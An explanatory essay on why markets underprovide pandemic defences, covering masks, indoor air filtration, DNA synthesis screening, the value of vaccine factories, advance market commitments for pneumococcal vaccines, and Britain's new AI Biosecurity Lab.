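Hospitals are the natural buyers of masks. But masks take up space and eventually expire, so a hospital trying to control its costs keeps little more than it ordinarily uses. Manufacturers have no reason to keep spare machines either. Prestige Ameritech, a Texas mask maker, expanded during the 2009 swine flu pandemic and nearly went bankrupt when demand collapsed. Masks are worth having early in a pandemic, before a vaccine exists. Glennerster, Che and colleagues report in *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*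 that free surgical masks reduced symptomatic infections by over 11% in a large trial in Bangladesh.

Employers and landlords are the most likely buyers of clean indoor air. Filters and ventilation have an advantage over other biological defences because they also reduce colds and flu in ordinary years. Suppose better filters for an office of 100 people cost $10,000 a year and prevent 30 days of sick leave, each worth $300 to the employer. The employer would gain $9,000, which is less than the filters cost, so it won't buy them, even if employees' families would gain another $5,000 from catching fewer colds. Tenants also can't see whether air is clean, so a landlord who improves it may struggle to charge higher rent.

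Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous requests by checking both the sequence and the customer. The company pays for the software and staff and has to manage the delays, while the benefit goes to the public. A customer who dislikes the checks can go to a competitor that skips them, so protection depends heavily on the least careful seller. Many companies screen voluntarily, but the software needs continual work. In October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported that existing tools missed some harmful proteins that AI had redesigned, and suppliers updated the tools in response. A law requiring every seller to screen would cost the government little and stop careful companies from losing business to those that don't screen. The European Commission proposed such a law in December 2025.

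Governments are the main buyers of vaccines for a future pandemic, and companies have several reasons not to prepare for their orders. Glennerster, Che and colleagues note that people won't pay for the protection their own vaccination gives to others, and that selling a treatment to someone already ill can be more profitable than selling a vaccine beforehand. Political pressure also keeps prices low during a pandemic, so a company that kept a factory idle for 20 years could not count on recovering the cost when one came.

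### What vaccine factories are worth

*Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) estimated the value of vaccine factories during the pandemic. It assumed that the pandemic was costing the world $1 trillion a month, double the International Monetary Fund's estimate of lost output, to allow for harm to health and education. It then modelled how much of that harm a given manufacturing capacity would prevent over two years. Capacity to make 3 billion courses a year (a course is all the doses one person needs) was worth $17.4 trillion, or about $5,800 per course of yearly capacity. Buyers were paying $6 to $40 a course.

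This comparison overstates the gap. The $5,800 is an average, and the first vaccines do the most good because they go to the people at greatest risk. Expanding capacity from three billion to four billion courses a year was worth $989 per additional course if the capacity was ready by April 2021 and $576 if it was ready by July. Capacity for one course a year can also produce more than one course over two years. Even with both corrections, another factory was worth several times what its vaccines would sell for.

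A company will build a vaccine factory if it expects to make a profit, even if it collects only part of the social value. But vaccine prices did little to reward speed. A company with an order for 100 million courses at $20 each earns $2 billion whether it delivers them in six months or eighteen, so it can save money by building a smaller factory. Governments could have paid for more speed. Alex Tabarrok, one of Castillo's co-authors, complained in *Market Design to Accelerate Vaccine Supply* (Marginal Revolution, 2021) that governments had spent trillions on fiscal support but perhaps $20 billion on vaccines.

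In *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023) estimated the value of building factories before the next pandemic. They used records of epidemics since 1600 to estimate what share of epidemics become large, and records from the past 20 years to estimate how often epidemics occur. By this method, the chance of a pandemic at least as severe as Covid-19 is about 1% a year. They valued each death at $1.3 million, estimated lost output from five past epidemics, and based the harm to education on school closures during Covid-19. The expected loss from pandemics came to $712 billion a year, 73% of it from deaths.

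The proposed programme would cost $60 billion upfront and $5 billion a year after that. With some further construction once a pandemic began, it would provide enough capacity to vaccinate 70% of the world within six months, about seven months sooner than if governments waited. Up to the end of the next major pandemic, it would prevent an extra $539 billion of harm in present value and cost an extra $35 billion, for a net gain of $504 billion.

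The cost is low partly because they assume manufacturers of routine vaccines would rent the spare capacity between pandemics, which would recover 70% of its cost. The table shows how the net gain changes with this and other assumptions. The figure for no rental income is calculated from their formula, and the rest are their own results.

| Assumption | Net gain from building in advance |
|---|---|
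| Baseline | $504 billion |
| No rental income | About $400 billion |
| Pandemics half as likely | $293 billion |
| Vaccines prevent 30% of the remaining harm, not 50% | $288 billion |
| Pandemics twice as likely | $749 billion |

The historical records contain no pathogens designed with AI, so the last row gives a rough idea of how much AI could add to the value of preparing. The estimate of lost output is the weakest part of the method because it rests on five epidemics, but lost output makes up only 16% of the expected loss.

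Glennerster and colleagues also find that the United States would gain $61 billion, or $183 per person, by building enough capacity for its own population. It would have good reason to do so even if no other country contributed. Free riding between countries therefore can't fully explain why governments have built so little.

### Panic and neglect

Domestic politics explains some of the rest. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters reward a president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, although the researchers estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. A politician who wants votes will therefore spend during an outbreak and cut back afterwards.

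American budgets have followed this pattern. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the federal government gave states more than $900 million a year to prepare for health emergencies. By 2020 the yearly grant had fallen to $675 million, even before adjusting for inflation. The government also handed out about 85 million N95 masks from the national stockpile during the 2009 swine flu pandemic and never replaced most of them. The stockpile held about 12 million in early 2020, when officials thought a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion.

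Covid-19 brought heavy spending, but much of the interest in preparing for the next pandemic soon faded. In 2022 the White House asked Congress for $88 billion over five years for pandemic preparedness, but Congress did not approve it. Manufacturers were already closing some production lines for mRNA vaccines, which are relatively quick to adapt to a new virus. Even at the world's peak output of 580 million doses a month, covering 70% of the population would have taken more than a year and a half.

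The American cuts went further in 2025. The health department cancelled awards to Moderna worth about $766 million for vaccines against bird flu and other pandemic influenza, then began winding down its other mRNA projects. In December the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund, offered up to $54 million for a late-stage trial of Moderna's bird flu vaccine. Donors can fund a single trial this way but can't replace a national programme.

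Britain has gone through both halves of the cycle at the Harwell science campus, near Oxford. In 2022 the government sold an unfinished public vaccine centre there to a private company. By July 2026 Moderna had opened an mRNA vaccine factory on the campus, and the government had pledged significant investment in a network of national biosecurity centres, according to its *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* (2026).

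### Creating a customer in advance

A company may not build a vaccine factory even if it expects a government to need the vaccine. Once the factory exists, the government can bargain the price down to little more than the cost of making each dose, and the company never recovers its investment. Donors can address this problem with an advance market commitment. Before the company builds, they promise to add a subsidy to the price of a vaccine that meets their specification, and in return the company accepts a limit on what it charges.

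The largest test began in 2009, with $1.5 billion from several governments and the Gates Foundation for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Poor countries were expected to need 200 million doses a year. A company that promised to supply X million of them each year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 a dose, would receive X/200 of the fund as a subsidy on its early sales (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, *Advance Market Commitments*, 2020).

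Take a company that promises 30 million doses a year. It will sell 300 million doses over the ten years, and its share of the fund is 30/200 of $1.5 billion, or $225 million. Suppose the factory costs $200 million and each dose costs $3 to make. Without the subsidy, the company earns 50 cents a dose, or $150 million in total, and loses $50 million on the project. With the subsidy, it makes a profit of $175 million. (This ignores interest, which would make the early subsidy more valuable compared with later sales.)

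Each company's share of the fund depended on the capacity it promised. If donors had simply paid a subsidy on every dose, a company without competitors could have built a small factory and still collected the whole $1.5 billion, though more slowly.

In 2010, GSK and Pfizer each promised to supply 30 million doses a year, and they later expanded their commitments. By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccines. Kremer and colleagues report that the programme had immunised more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. They compared the programme with rotavirus vaccination, which had donor support but no advance commitment. Coverage in poor countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine. If pneumococcal coverage had risen only as fast as rotavirus coverage, 67 million fewer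 infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine.

The commitment's share of the credit is less certain. Kremer and colleagues, who helped design it, acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without it. *Unjournal Evals*, a set of signed outside reviews of their paper, recommends further checks on the estimates. An independent evaluation, Boston Consulting Group's *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015), called the speed of uptake unprecedented but pointed out that Gavi, the vaccine alliance that ran the scheme, had also spent $1.184 billion of other money on the vaccines. By then the commitment itself had paid out $851 million.

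The commitment did little for research. GSK's and Pfizer's vaccines were already in late development when donors chose the disease, and Boston Consulting Group found that the money had not sped up the work of companies further behind. A second evaluation, published by Gavi, also found no evidence that the commitment had accelerated the development of new vaccines. Donors held back part of the fund in the hope of attracting a third manufacturer, so GSK and Pfizer expanded less than they might have, and shortages delayed the vaccine's introduction in some countries.

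Activists also argued that $3.50 a dose was well above the cost of manufacturing. Both companies kept supplying the vaccine when the price fell to $2.90, which supports their argument. Kremer and colleagues accept that at least one of the companies would probably have taken less from the start, but argue that donors had more to lose by offering too little than too much. They calculate that $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if there was at least a 4% chance that the companies would refuse the lower price, though this figure depends on how else donors would have used the savings. A third manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, qualified in 2019, and poorer countries can now buy a vaccine for $2 a dose, according to SECURE PCV's *What's New in Pneumococcal Disease Control* (2026).

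Donors could specify a pneumococcal vaccine because they knew the disease. For a pathogen that doesn't exist yet, a government can instead pay manufacturers to keep capacity ready. Castillo and colleagues recommend buying capacity rather than doses even during a pandemic, because paying for a new production line shortens everyone's wait, whereas ordering doses from a fixed supply makes other countries wait longer. Germany signed standby contracts with five manufacturers in 2022. In 2023 the European Commission contracted to reserve capacity for 325 million doses a year, at a cost of up to €160 million a year, or about 50 cents a dose.

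Standby contracts can fail if nobody uses the factory. The American company Emergent BioSolutions had a contract to keep capacity in reserve, but when it began making Covid-19 vaccine, contamination ruined millions of doses. Glennerster and colleagues therefore recommend using reserve factories for routine vaccines between pandemics, which keeps staff in practice and reveals faults early.

Prizes suit a goal that a funder can define without knowing who is best placed to reach it. Glennerster, Che and colleagues suggest one for the first company to win approval for a vaccine against Lassa fever, a viral disease found in West Africa. The funder pays nothing if everyone fails, but companies must finance years of research themselves and trust a later government to pay. The pneumococcal commitment did little for early research, so a prize for a difficult vaccine would probably need grants alongside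 it.

### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

Britain is using grants and donated AI to speed up the early stages of a response to biological threats. In October 2026, as part of a wider AI package, the government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in support from AI companies. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) calls it the first organisation of its kind in the world. The lab will be an independent non-profit, and its first projects will aim to detect new threats earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster.

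*UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies' share consists of credits, model access and technical help rather than cash. These could help scientists design a vaccine, but they can't pay for clinical trials, laboratory staff or refrigerators. The lab will have to cover such costs with its public money or the philanthropic donations the government hopes to attract.

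The lab plans to work with Britain's health, animal health and defence agencies and its medicines regulator, so it may avoid the mistake Moulange describes, which is building tools that nobody has asked for. But the lab addresses only part of the delay. Producing enough vaccine for 70% of the world took about two years from the detection of Covid-19, and Glennerster and colleagues attribute most of that time to expanding production, not to discovering or approving vaccines. If AI designed the next vaccine in a day, people would still have to wait for factories to make it. Moderna's plant at Harwell will help with production in Britain. If countries shared the cost of the $60 billion programme in proportion to GDP, Britain would contribute about $2 billion, roughly 15 times the public money for the lab.
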